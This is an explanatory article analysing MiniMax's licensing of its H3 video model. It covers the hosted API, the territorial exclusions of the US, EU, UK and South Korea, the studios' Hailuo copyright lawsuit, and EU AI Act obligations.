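The simplest way to use H3 in the United States, the EU, the UK or South Korea is through a hosted API, which runs the model on someone else's servers. This is enough for someone who only wants finished clips, but not for a developer who wants to run H3 offline or a researcher who wants to study the weights, because API customers never receive the weights. People there who want to run the weights themselves need a separate license from MiniMax. For commercial work, they can try to buy one through Comfy.

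### The hosted API

MiniMax promises to keep the H3 API available globally in the Q&A that opens *Any License Question Ask here!*, its license discussion on Hugging Face. Customers can buy access on MiniMax's own site or from official partners, 박 reported for iNews24. Comfy offered H3 on its hosted service, Comfy Cloud, the day the weights came out, according to *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* (Rob and Rolland, 2026). A Comfy Cloud subscription includes commercial rights to clips made there. In August, Atlas Cloud charged $0.14 per second of video, or $0.70 for a five-second clip, and listed MiniMax's own price as slightly lower.

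The API terms contain good evidence that MiniMax accepts American customers. According to Atlas Cloud, customers can choose the United States as their service region, and the terms then exclude technical data covered by US arms export rules and patient data covered by US health privacy rules. These exceptions would be pointless if Americans couldn't use the service.

MiniMax has promised global access but does not guarantee it. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), which apply generally to all its services, access can depend on "geographic availability", and the company may suspend or discontinue a service at any time, subject to the terms for the particular product. A studio in Chicago that builds its work around the API could therefore lose access to it, while a studio in Tokyo that has downloaded the weights would still have a working model if MiniMax shut the API down.

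### Does the control argument hold up?

MiniMax treats the API and the weights differently because it controls the API's servers, where it can build in protections against misuse involving minors, copyright measures, content filters and anything else the law requires. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these safeguards.

This is true but incomplete. A company that hosts a model can refuse a prompt, check a clip before delivering it and close an abuser's account. If a court ordered MiniMax to stop generating a particular film character, the company could change its filters but not a copy of the model on a hard drive in Ohio.

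MiniMax can't change the weights on anyone's computer once they've been downloaded, but it still lets people in Canada have them. Its lack of control therefore explains why the API and the weights have different rules, but not why the rules for the weights differ between countries. MiniMax attributes those differences to local regulation and, in the United States, also to the Hollywood studios' lawsuit against it.

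MiniMax's treatment of an earlier open-weight model, M3, also suggests that losing control is not decisive. On its *Terms & Policy* page, the company publishes a summary of M3's training data "to support customers who intend to deploy our models in the European Union". MiniMax last updated the summary on July 22, about a week before it announced H3, and had already appointed an EU representative, Prighter GmbH. The company could reasonably reply that M3 doesn't generate video, and that video raises harder questions about copyright and people's likenesses, but that would mean it is worried about video rather than open weights in general.

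Running the servers doesn't prevent every problem either. The studios are suing over Hailuo, a service that MiniMax hosts itself. Atlas Cloud also describes an official H3 demonstration in which the prompt named a well-known sportswear site as a style reference. The prompt didn't ask for a logo, but H3 drew a legible copy of the company's real trademark. MiniMax may have made this clip without the filters that customers get, so it isn't a fair test of them, but MiniMax chose to publish it.

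Some of the servers probably don't belong to MiniMax. Comfy presumably runs H3 for its Comfy Cloud subscribers on machines it owns or rents, in which case MiniMax depends on Comfy to apply the safeguards, as it would on an American company with a separate license. MiniMax seems willing to accept a promise instead of direct control as long as it knows who is making it. The public license also requires safeguards from anyone who offers H3 to others, but MiniMax has no list of the people who have accepted that license. The control argument is more convincing if it is about having a known company to hold responsible.

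### How the API terms compare with the H3 license

MiniMax's API terms, called the Open Platform terms, took effect on March 30, 2026, four months before H3 came out. The table compares the API provisions that Atlas Cloud quotes or summarizes with the H3 license. The API terms apply to people who buy access from MiniMax. Customers of another host, such as Atlas Cloud or Comfy Cloud, have to check that company's terms.

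| | MiniMax's API terms | H3 license |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Worldwide | No rights in the four territories, and no showing of Outputs there |
| Ownership of clips | Customers keep their rights in what they upload and generate | MiniMax claims no rights in Outputs |
| Use of customer data | MiniMax may use uploads and clips to improve its services | MiniMax receives no data when the model runs locally |
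| Claims by third parties | MiniMax defends customers against some patent and copyright claims | Users must defend MiniMax |
| Revenue above $20 million | No extra permission | Prior written authorization |
| Credit to MiniMax | None | The name "MiniMax H3" in the user interface of a commercial product |

The two documents differ little on ownership. API customers "retain" their ownership rights in generated clips, so MiniMax won't claim them. Neither document can give a user copyright in a clip if the law in their country doesn't protect AI-generated work.

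The difference over data matters more, especially to agencies that work on unreleased products. Suppose an agency in London uploads photographs of a phone that its client hasn't announced. Under the API terms, MiniMax may use the photographs and the finished clips to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". An agency in Tokyo could avoid this by running H3 on its own computers, but the one in London would need a separate license first. The exclusion therefore pushes agencies that want to use H3 toward hosted services, even for confidential work. They could look for a host with stricter terms, but they would still have to send it the photographs.

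On third-party claims, the API terms are better for the customer, though by less than the table suggests. To have MiniMax defend a claim, the customer must:

- report the claim promptly
- give MiniMax sole control of the defense
- help with the case
- be up to date with fees
- have stayed within the agreed use of the service

MiniMax does not cover claims that arise from the customer's own data, from combining the service with something MiniMax didn't supply, or from continuing after a notice to stop. The exception for customer data could be large, because H3 can build a clip from images, video and sound that the user provides. If a studio uploads a still from a film and the film's owner sues over the resulting clip, MiniMax could argue that the claim arose from the still. The studio would then have to defend itself, because this section of the API terms provides its only remedy for such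 claims.

### Applying for a separate license

People in an excluded territory who need the weights can apply to MiniMax through an online form. In August, the form was on Feishu, a workplace platform from the Chinese company ByteDance. It requires the full legal name of the applicant's company. According to 박, MiniMax also looks at the applicant's compliance systems and safeguards.

Applicants must commit to "robust compliance controls and guardrails" that fully meet local legal and regulatory requirements. An ifeng article attributes the American version of this condition to a post on X by Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations. MiniMax hasn't said in the discussion which controls it wants, which makes applying harder. The company excluded these places partly because it considers their rules unsettled, yet it asks applicants to comply with those rules in full. Unlike a film studio,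 a hobbyist probably can't hire a lawyer to work out what that involves.

One developer asked MiniMax exactly what a hobbyist would have to demonstrate. Lee replied "apply will auto get access" and linked to the form.

Lee's reply suggests that nobody at MiniMax decides on applications, which is hard to reconcile with the Q&A. There, MiniMax promises to review each deployment and confirm that the applicant has implemented appropriate safeguards, and says it "may" authorize use only after that. The company's separate statement to American users is looser. It offers licenses to applicants who *commit* to implementing safeguards, so a promise to add them later might be enough.

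Lee may have meant that access follows automatically once MiniMax has approved the application. Or the form may work like the terms people accept when they install software, so that making the required commitments is enough. Atlas Cloud takes this second view and calls the form "effectively self-serve". But Lee was answering one developer in a few words, and the Q&A is the more considered statement. An applicant should therefore wait for a written license rather than treat sending the form as permission, and should check that the license covers showing clips in their territory as well as running the model there.

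If approval really is automatic, the license would do little to prevent misuse. Another commenter asked how MiniMax would verify that licensees weren't misusing the model, and nobody in the discussion answered. Automatic approval could still help MiniMax legally, since the company would have a record of each American licensee's promise to follow American law. The ifeng article gives a similar account, in which Americans can use H3 if they take on the responsibility themselves.

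In the same discussion, a developer without a company complained that the company name was mandatory and wanted MiniMax to issue the authorization to them "as a natural person". MiniMax told them to enter "Personal/None", which doesn't settle whether the license will name the applicant as its holder. An individual who receives a license should check that it names them, because a license issued to "None" would be awkward to rely on in a dispute.

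Under section IV.1, a company with more than $20 million in annual commercial revenue requests authorization by email, not through the form. A Los Angeles studio above that threshold therefore seems to need permission for both its location and its revenue. The studio would be sensible to ask MiniMax for one document that covers both.

Chinese law also affects whether MiniMax can license its models abroad. On October 23, MiniMax announced that it had completed the export registration that China's Ministry of Commerce requires for open-sourcing several models and licensing them overseas, according to 每经网's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The report doesn't name the models, which are recent and upcoming ones and may well include H3. The registration removes a possible obstacle under Chinese law, but people in the four territories still need MiniMax's permission to use the weights.

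### Buying a license from Comfy

Companies that want a standard commercial contract can get one from Comfy. Its Professional license covers up to ten users for a fixed monthly fee. Its Enterprise license is an annual agreement with no limit on users. Comfy doesn't publish prices for either. Buyers may use their clips commercially, do work for clients and fine-tune H3 on their own characters, style or products.

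Comfy describes the licenses as "available globally", which most readers would take to include the four territories. Its promise of "full commercial rights to your outputs" supports this reading, since those rights would be of little use to an advertising agency in Berlin that couldn't show its clips in Germany.

However, Comfy's help page doesn't name any of the four territories or explain how the paid license affects section V.4. "Available globally" could describe where Comfy sells licenses rather than where buyers may run the model. A license sold to a Berlin agency would presumably cover use in Berlin, but the agency should still ask for a contract that names Germany and expressly allows it to run the model and show the clips there. If Comfy can't provide one, the agency should apply to MiniMax.

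Comfy's license also covers only commercial work, so it doesn't obviously help a hobbyist in Manchester or a university laboratory in Boston. They would have to use MiniMax's form.

Comfy's claim that all local commercial use requires a paid license conflicts with the free tier in the August terms. MiniMax probably hadn't dropped the free tier when Comfy updated its page. *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026), published on November 4, still describes free commercial use for eligible users and the $20 million threshold as terms of the public license. 江 could have relied on an old copy, but the article is two months newer than Comfy's page and describes the license in more detail.

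Comfy's statement is correct for customers in the four territories. The public license grants nothing there, so even a two-person studio in Chicago needs permission and can't rely on the revenue threshold. A company in Tokyo with $5 million in revenue, however, probably doesn't need Comfy's license for ordinary commercial work. Comfy may have written the page for customers in the four territories, or it may have left out an exemption that reduces its sales.

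The exclusion therefore creates potential customers for paid licenses. 钛媒体's *免费的代价*, a Chinese commentary from September, argues that the licenses of Chinese open models are becoming a way to charge for them, and names MiniMax as one of three examples. H3 fits this description, since the four territories are large advertising markets and no company there gets the free tier. This gives MiniMax a commercial reason to keep the list of excluded territories, though it doesn't establish that the company drew up the list to make money.

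### What Pika and the NVIDIA team did

Two prominent groups with American members released projects based on H3 in late October. Both modified the model, which the public license doesn't allow in the United States.

On October 28, researchers from NVIDIA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, according to 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*. The project regenerates low-resolution clips at 2K or 4K, so it is in effect a downloadable substitute for the 2K stage that MiniMax had held back.

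The researchers left H3's main parameters unchanged and trained a LoRA, a small set of additional parameters that adjusts how a model behaves. In their own test, enlarging, refining and decoding a clip of about five seconds took 22 seconds on one high-end NVIDIA processor, down from 87 seconds before optimization.

Two days later, the American video company Pika released Pika H3 Flex, which generates picture and sound together in 6 steps instead of 50. Pika first trained H3 further on its own collection of video and audio, then distilled the result so that it needed fewer steps. Finally, it used feedback on the clips to improve how they looked and how well they followed instructions. Pika published the resulting adapters, which are also small additions to H3, and sells higher-resolution video through its own hosted API.

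There is better evidence that the NVIDIA team has permission than that Pika does. 江 reports that MiniMax authorized the NVIDIA project. 江 also writes that "NVIDIA and other" projects involve authorization, which might include Pika, but never states that Pika has a license. The 东方财富网 column describes both projects in detail without discussing permission. Pika may well have a license that neither article mentions, since it is a well-known company that publicly announced its use of H3, and doing so without a license would have been an obvious legal risk.

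Even for the NVIDIA team, 江 doesn't quote the authorization or describe its terms, so it isn't clear whether the team applied through the form, paid for the license or negotiated a special agreement. 江 suggests that large companies want custom development and technical support as well as the legal right to use the weights. This points to a negotiated agreement, though the passage is about companies in general. The case shows that MiniMax licenses H3 to groups with American members, but it is weak evidence about how MiniMax would treat a freelancer in Seoul.

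Neither release clearly gives other Americans permission to use H3. An adapter works only with the original model, so someone in Ohio who downloads Pika's files also needs a copy of H3-Base, and therefore a license for it. Another modified version, videorebirth's *hyperflow*, which speeds up H3, comes with an explicit notice that people in the four territories need MiniMax's own permission to use the weights. The person in Ohio could instead use Pika's hosted API, in which case Pika runs the model and needs the permission.

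## Why did MiniMax exclude the United States?

MiniMax attributes the American exclusion mainly to a lawsuit. In its license discussion on Hugging Face, the company wrote that the exclusion "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios". The Q&A at the top of the same page cites both the lawsuit and American AI regulation, which MiniMax calls "a rapidly changing landscape".

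The lawsuit is probably the more important of the two reasons. MiniMax doesn't name any American rule that H3 might break, and it also cites unsettled regulation for the other three territories. According to ifeng, Ryan Lee mentioned only the lawsuit when he answered critics on X. Still, citing regulation lets MiniMax justify keeping the exclusion after the case ends.

### The lawsuit over Hailuo

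On September 16, 2025, twelve companies belonging to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in the federal court for the Central District of California over Hailuo, MiniMax's hosted service for making images and short videos. The defendants are MiniMax; Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, which does business under the MiniMax name; and Nanonoble. Nanonoble is also the licensor of H3, so it would grant any rights Americans received in the model.

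The studios allege in *Disney v. Minimax* (2025) that MiniMax used countless unauthorized copies of their films and shows to develop Hailuo, and that the service copies their characters for anyone who asks. The prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced a video of Yoda, and a request for Bart Simpson on a skateboard produced a picture of him. The studios say that Hailuo made these using data about their works "embodied within the Hailuo AI model". If a court accepted that claim, the ruling could matter a great deal for H3, because MiniMax has published the model itself.

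Much of the complaint concerns advertising. MiniMax promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and the studios reproduce advertisements showing the Joker, Groot and Spider-Man. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

The studios say they asked MiniMax to adopt the copyright safeguards that several other AI services use, and that MiniMax didn't adopt them. They point out that Hailuo already blocked some violence and nudity, so MiniMax could presumably have blocked characters such as Darth Vader too.

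Disney, Universal and Warner Bros Discovery want damages of up to $150,000 for each copyrighted work, according to PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator* (2025), which called the case the first of its kind in the US against a Chinese AI firm. They also want MiniMax's profits from the alleged infringement and a court order to stop it from offering Hailuo "without appropriate copyright protections", according to Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright Infringement* (2025). MiniMax could keep selling Hailuo to Americans under such an order if it added adequate filters.

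### The May 2026 ruling and what followed

In April 2026, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that an American court had no authority over them and that the studios had not shown they owned copyrights in the characters, as distinct from the films. Nanonoble also argued that American copyright law did not apply to the training because it took place outside the United States. It objected that the studios relied mainly on 52 videos their own lawyers had made with Hailuo, and that "a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright", according to the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026).

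Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions on May 22. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, gives his reasons:

- *Authority over the defendants.* They had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark in the United States, which was enough of a connection at this stage.
- *Copyright in characters.* Copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the whole film, and the studios had identified dozens of well-known ones.
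- *Generated clips.* The lawyers' samples made it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted".
- *Responsibility for users.* The studios had plausibly alleged that MiniMax encouraged infringement by using their characters to advertise what Hailuo could do.

He also let the claim about training proceed. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes his overall finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". A judge deciding this kind of motion assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The studios still have to prove them, and Nanonoble can raise the question of where the training took place again once there is evidence.

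In June, Nanonoble filed a counterclaim arguing that the studios had to cover the cost of their own lawsuit. Hailuo's terms of use require users to compensate Nanonoble for claims that arise from their use of the tool, and the studios' lawyers and investigators had used it to produce their evidence. *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use in Disney’s Answer* (2026) notes that if the counterclaim succeeded, the studios could win the case and still lose money. The studios replied that the terms are unenforceable in this situation.

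In early August, 박 reported that the case had moved on to its merits, namely whether MiniMax infringed the studios' copyrights. The case still appeared to be at that stage in early December 2026, with no reported settlement, trial or final judgment.

### What the exclusion could do for MiniMax in court

MiniMax hasn't explained how excluding Americans from H3 helps it in this case. The studios filed their complaint ten months before H3 existed, so the exclusion can't undo anything MiniMax did with Hailuo. At most, it could make it harder for the studios to add H3 to the dispute, or make H3 less damaging if they do. The lawyers quoted above wrote before H3 came out and were explaining the law that applied to Hailuo, so applying it to H3 is an inference.

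#### Copies made in the United States

American copyright law generally applies to copying that happens in the United States, which is why Nanonoble stressed that it trained its models elsewhere. Publishing the weights weakens that defense, because if someone in Ohio downloads H3, there is a copy of the model in the United States. The studios could argue that the weights contain their works in some form, and that MiniMax is therefore distributing copies of those works to Americans. Whether weights count as a copy of their training material is legally disputed, and a careful defendant would prefer not to test the question during another case.

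If someone in Ohio downloads H3, the exclusion lets MiniMax argue that it never authorized the download. That argument is less convincing because MiniMax did not make H3 difficult to download.

For clips, however, MiniMax has a better argument with H3 than with Hailuo that somebody else made the infringing copy. When a Hailuo subscriber in Los Angeles asks for Darth Vader, MiniMax's own service generates the video. The studios also allege that Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites, then stores a copy on a server near the subscriber. When someone runs H3 at home, they make the clip on their own computer, and MiniMax may never know about it.

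The lawsuit does help explain why the license restricts where people may show their clips. A Spider-Man video made in Tokyo and shown in Chicago could infringe Disney's American copyright, even though no one ran the model in the US. But Exhibit A already prohibits using H3 to infringe other people's intellectual property in any country. For clips without anyone else's characters, the territorial ban gives MiniMax little extra protection against the studios. The ban's main advantage may be that MiniMax can object to a clip shown in the US without having to argue about whether it infringes.

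#### Responsibility for what users do

The studios could also try to hold MiniMax liable for infringement by people who run H3 themselves. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court made one form of it, contributory liability, much harder to prove. In *Cox v. Sony*, an internet provider had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers. The court held that a company must have intended the infringement, and that knowing about it isn't enough. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can show intent in only two ways, by proving that the company actively encouraged infringement or that it provided a service with no substantial lawful use.

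H3 clearly has lawful uses, such as making a cartoon about one's own dog. MiniMax would therefore probably not be liable merely for knowing that some Americans would use the weights to make Spider-Man clips. That makes the exclusion less necessary than it would have been a year earlier.

The studios are now arguing over the limits of *Cox* in a separate case against Midjourney, an American company that sells an AI image generator. In July, Midjourney argued that the contributory claim must fail because there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The studios responded in August that Midjourney had misread the decision, which still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to *Disney, Warner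 Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* (Law360).

MiniMax is in a weaker position than a company that only offers a tool. Nanonoble relied on *Cox* in its April motion, but Blumenfeld let the claim proceed because of the Hailuo advertisements. For H3, much would depend on how MiniMax promoted it. A launch video full of Marvel characters would harm MiniMax more than a license that included Americans, and excluding the United States wouldn't undo that harm.

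Some risk remains, as a lawsuit against NVIDIA shows. Authors sued the company over scripts that allegedly helped its customers download a dataset containing pirated books. The judge let the claim continue because the scripts, unlike NVIDIA's wider software, plausibly had no lawful purpose. H3 differs from those scripts because it can generate video for many purposes, but an adapter trained only to draw Spider-Man might resemble them.

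The other case is closer to MiniMax's situation. A photographer said he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific pictures and it had ignored them. The court allowed his claims to go ahead and noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. If Disney complained about a copy of H3 in Ohio, MiniMax couldn't remove it, but could point out that it had never licensed that copy. A license that excludes the whole country is at least discouragement, and Frankfurt Kurnit read *Cox* to mean that even halfhearted discouragement isn't encouragement.

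#### Evidence of intent

Intent matters for damages as well as for secondary liability. The studios want $150,000 for each work, the maximum for willful infringement, and they describe MiniMax's conduct as "willful and brazen". Because of the exclusion, MiniMax can tell a jury that, after the studios objected to Hailuo, it withheld its next video model from Americans unless they committed to safeguards. This argument works even if thousands of Americans ignore the license, because it concerns what MiniMax intended.

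The studios could use the same facts against MiniMax. The company has publicly linked H3's license to a lawsuit over copied characters, which suggests that it knew H3 might copy them too. It then released the weights to most of the world without the API filters that it calls important. A jury might conclude that MiniMax was being cautious, or that it recognized the problem and published the model anyway.

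The exclusion also has a drawback for MiniMax. Nanonoble's counterclaim depends on the studios' investigators having accepted Hailuo's terms when they signed in. The H3 license contains a similar promise, but it probably doesn't bind an investigator in California, who receives no rights under it. If the investigator downloaded H3 and generated Darth Vader, Nanonoble could complain about unauthorized use of the model, but it would have trouble making Disney pay its legal bills.

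### The API and Hugging Face

MiniMax still sells H3 to American customers through its API, which seems odd for a company worried about an American lawsuit over a hosted video service. MiniMax generates the API clips itself and charges for them, so it is more directly connected to any infringement than it would be if someone ran the model at home.

The studios are asking for a Hailuo with copyright protections, which MiniMax could add because it runs the service. This partly supports MiniMax's argument that the API is easier to control than the weights. Selling the API while withholding the weights is therefore consistent with the lawsuit being the reason for the exclusion, but it also shows that MiniMax will accept some American legal risk to earn revenue.

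MiniMax's choice of Hugging Face, an American company, to host the files is harder to explain. MiniMax also doesn't appear to block American downloads. A commenter in the MiniMax discussion predicted that only companies would comply with the exclusion, because they have more to lose. If the studios accuse MiniMax of distributing H3 in the United States, they can cite the download page, and the license won't change where the files were downloaded.

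MiniMax had a good commercial reason to use Hugging Face, since developers in Japan and India also look for models there. But the company could have asked users to request access before downloading if its priority had been to keep copies out of the United States. It didn't, which suggests that the exclusion is mainly meant to show what MiniMax authorized. The exclusion does little to keep the model away from Americans, but it could still be useful in court, especially on intent.

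### Legal defense or geopolitics

Chinese coverage rejected some readers' suspicion that MiniMax, a Chinese company, had a political motive for excluding Americans. CBINEWS called the restriction a defensive measure against existing legal risk and wrote that MiniMax wanted to avoid weakening its position in the American proceedings. ifeng wrote that the explanation was less conspiratorial than many believed, and its headline called the exclusion the Americans' own fault.

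Both articles rely on Lee's post, so they add little independent evidence of MiniMax's motives. The company's behavior is better evidence. MiniMax sells API access to Americans, invites them to apply for the weights and reportedly authorized a project by NVIDIA researchers. It would be unlikely to do any of this if it were trying to deny Chinese technology to the United States.

The ifeng headline is overstated, though. The studios sued over Hailuo, and MiniMax itself decided how to license H3. No court is known to have ordered the exclusion. The lawsuit also doesn't explain why people in the European Union or South Korea can't use the weights. MiniMax attributes those exclusions to the rules there.

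### ByteDance's agreement with the studios

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and developer of the rival video model Seedance, has negotiated with Hollywood. On August 18, about two weeks after MiniMax released the H3 weights, World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* reported a "first-of-its-kind" agreement between ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group. The agreement is meant to protect the creative industry from AI video and image models, and it followed an AI-generated video with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt.

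MiniMax could seek a similar agreement, perhaps as part of a settlement. An agreement on Hailuo and the API would be easier to reach than one on H3's weights, because MiniMax can add filters to those services and respond to complaints. The studios might insist that MiniMax keep the weights away from Americans, in which case a settlement would make the exclusion permanent.

Settling with the studios would not protect MiniMax from other copyright owners whose work it may have used. In October, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case in which YouTube creators accuse ByteDance of scraping millions of videos to train its video models, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. MiniMax has not published H3's training data, so outsiders can't easily judge how many other copyright owners might have a similar complaint.

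## Why did MiniMax exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea?

MiniMax says it excluded all three because their rules on AI-generated video are still changing. In the Q&A, it lists its concerns as likeness (realistic videos of actual people), copyright, content safety and responsible deployment. It discusses the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in one sentence. It covers the UK and South Korea together in another, citing "similar regulatory uncertainties" without naming a law.

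MiniMax presents releasing the weights immediately for part of the world, and extending the license later, as better than holding them back until every jurisdiction reached "complete regulatory clarity". It therefore describes the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". The Decoder reports that ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, a closed video model, on the same day as H3, so MiniMax might also have lost customers by waiting.

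MiniMax could instead have let Europeans use the weights if they labeled their clips, or asked everyone to register before downloading. Strict or changing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the H3 license covers China, which has required labels on AI-generated video since September 2025, and India, which introduced its own labeling rules in February 2026. The explanation depends on what the law in each excluded territory would require of MiniMax if it released the weights there.

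### Does the EU's AI Act cover H3?

The AI Act has special rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Video generators can qualify. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

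MiniMax hasn't published how much computation it used to train H3, but the amount can be roughly estimated. Training a transformer takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, the small unit of text or video that the model processes. With 33 billion parameters, H3 would pass the threshold after about 500 billion tokens. If MiniMax trained it on a million hours of video, it would reach that total at only 140 tokens per second of footage. Video models commonly use thousands, so H3 is almost certainly over the threshold.

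The Commission makes an exception for large models that do one narrow job, such as enlarging images or composing music. H3 is unlikely to qualify because it can generate a scene from text, edit existing footage, animate a photograph and make characters speak.

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train has it. H3 would have to be trained on about 50 trillion tokens to reach that level, so it may well fall short. If H3 did reach it, MiniMax would have to keep assessing the model's risks and protect it against theft and misuse, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing the weights.

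### The API already brings the EU duties

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to developers who build products with the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

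These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to impose fines was due to start a year later, on the day the H3 license took effect. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

The matching dates suggest a connection, and MiniMax mentions in its Q&A that enforcement has started, but the timing may just reflect its release schedule. The power to order a withdrawal is more relevant to MiniMax's argument, because the company could withdraw the API but not weights that people had already downloaded.

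The main problem with MiniMax's explanation is that the company sells API access worldwide. The European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market once its developer offers it there, whether as a download or through an API. MiniMax therefore appears to have all five duties for H3 already, and withholding the weights from Europeans doesn't remove any of them.

MiniMax also knows how to comply, because it has done so for M3, which accepts images and video but produces only text. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training data included more than ten trillion tokens of text, a billion images and a million hours of video. Some of the data came from MiniMax's own web crawler and from users of its other products. MiniMax writes that the crawler obeys websites' requests not to collect their content for AI training.

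A similar summary for H3 might be awkward while MiniMax is fighting the Hollywood studios over its training data, though the M3 summary contains little that would help an opposing lawyer. In it, MiniMax describes the video training data only as "publicly available and/or licensed multi-domain audiovisual content" and lists the types of websites it crawled without naming any sites. The Commission might not accept so little detail for a video model.

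On August 1, MiniMax's *Transparency* page linked to a summary for M3 but not for H3, which was already available as a hosted service. The company may have published one since. If it hasn't, the territorial limits in the H3 license don't excuse it, because the duty to publish a summary comes from offering H3 through the API.

MiniMax also says it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act. The Commission intends to focus on checking whether companies that follow the code keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting fines. MiniMax therefore faces less risk from EU enforcement than a company that must prove its compliance another way.

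### What excluding the EU does for MiniMax

The exclusion could still protect MiniMax from responsibility for other companies' products. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a video app with the H3 weights and offers it in Paris. The European Commission would normally treat MiniMax as the provider of the model inside the app. But if MiniMax has excluded the model's use and distribution in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other companies' products, the Commission would treat the Singapore company as the provider instead.

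Section V.4 of the H3 license fits this exception so well that MiniMax's lawyers may have written it with the exception in mind. The Singapore company would breach its license and would also have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen.

However, the exception may not cover MiniMax. The Commission doesn't discuss what happens when a developer sells access to a model through an API in the EU but excludes the EU from its license for the weights. MiniMax could argue that it is responsible for the API and the Singapore company for the app. The Commission could reply that the app and the API use the same model, which MiniMax itself put on the EU market. MiniMax also offers separate licenses to Europeans, and the exclusion no longer applies to anyone who receives one.

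The AI Act may also explain why the license bans showing clips in the EU. The Act applies to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system if its output is used in the EU. An agency in Singapore that makes an advertisement with H3 and runs it in Berlin could therefore have duties under EU law. Those duties would mostly fall on the agency rather than MiniMax, because this rule covers finished AI systems, not models. MiniMax may still have wanted to keep H3 clips out of the EU as a precaution.

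### Could the open-source exemption help?

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk. H3 wouldn't qualify even if MiniMax deleted the EU from its list of excluded territories. For this exemption, the European Commission requires a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. Its examples of disqualifying terms include limits based on the number of users and a requirement to buy a separate license for certain commercial uses, and H3's $20 million revenue threshold is very similar to these. The ban on using H3 to improve other AI models would also be hard to defend, since the Commission allows few restrictions beyond credit, sharing terms and proportionate safety rules.

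To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, MiniMax would have to let even the largest film studio use H3 for free. It wants to charge big companies, so it doesn't qualify, and this makes a European release slightly more burdensome. The exemption wouldn't save it much work, because MiniMax already has an EU representative and open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. A more permissive license therefore wouldn't solve the copyright problem that MiniMax describes.

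### Labels and copyright in the EU

The control argument is stronger for labels. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide video generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. Open-source systems aren't exempt. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by that date until February 2027 to add the marks, but the European Parliament wanted a shorter delay. H3's hosted service came out in July, so it might get the extra time, but an app that someone first built with the weights in September would not.

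MiniMax can mark every clip made through its API, but it can't mark clips that someone in Paris makes by running the model at home. It could have used the license to require those users to mark their clips, but it only encourages them to label clips as AI-generated. This makes it harder to believe that European labeling rules were a decisive concern.

Copyright is a better reason to treat the weights differently from the API, although MiniMax doesn't give it explicitly. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for musicians. The court found that OpenAI's language models had memorized song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. If another court applied this reasoning to H3 and found that the model had memorized scenes from films, anyone who distributed the weights in Germany might be distributing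 copies of those scenes. Selling API access wouldn't give customers a copy of the weights.

The Munich ruling creates a legal risk specific to publishing weights, whereas most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply to the API. The ruling came from a court of first instance and concerned text that users could retrieve with simple prompts. It doesn't establish that every video model contains copies of its training material.

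### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is a general AI law like the EU's, but with much lighter requirements. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label what it produces. If a video is realistic enough to be mistaken for real footage, the business must make clear that it was generated by AI. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects people in Korea. Foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if their revenue or number of Korean users is high enough.

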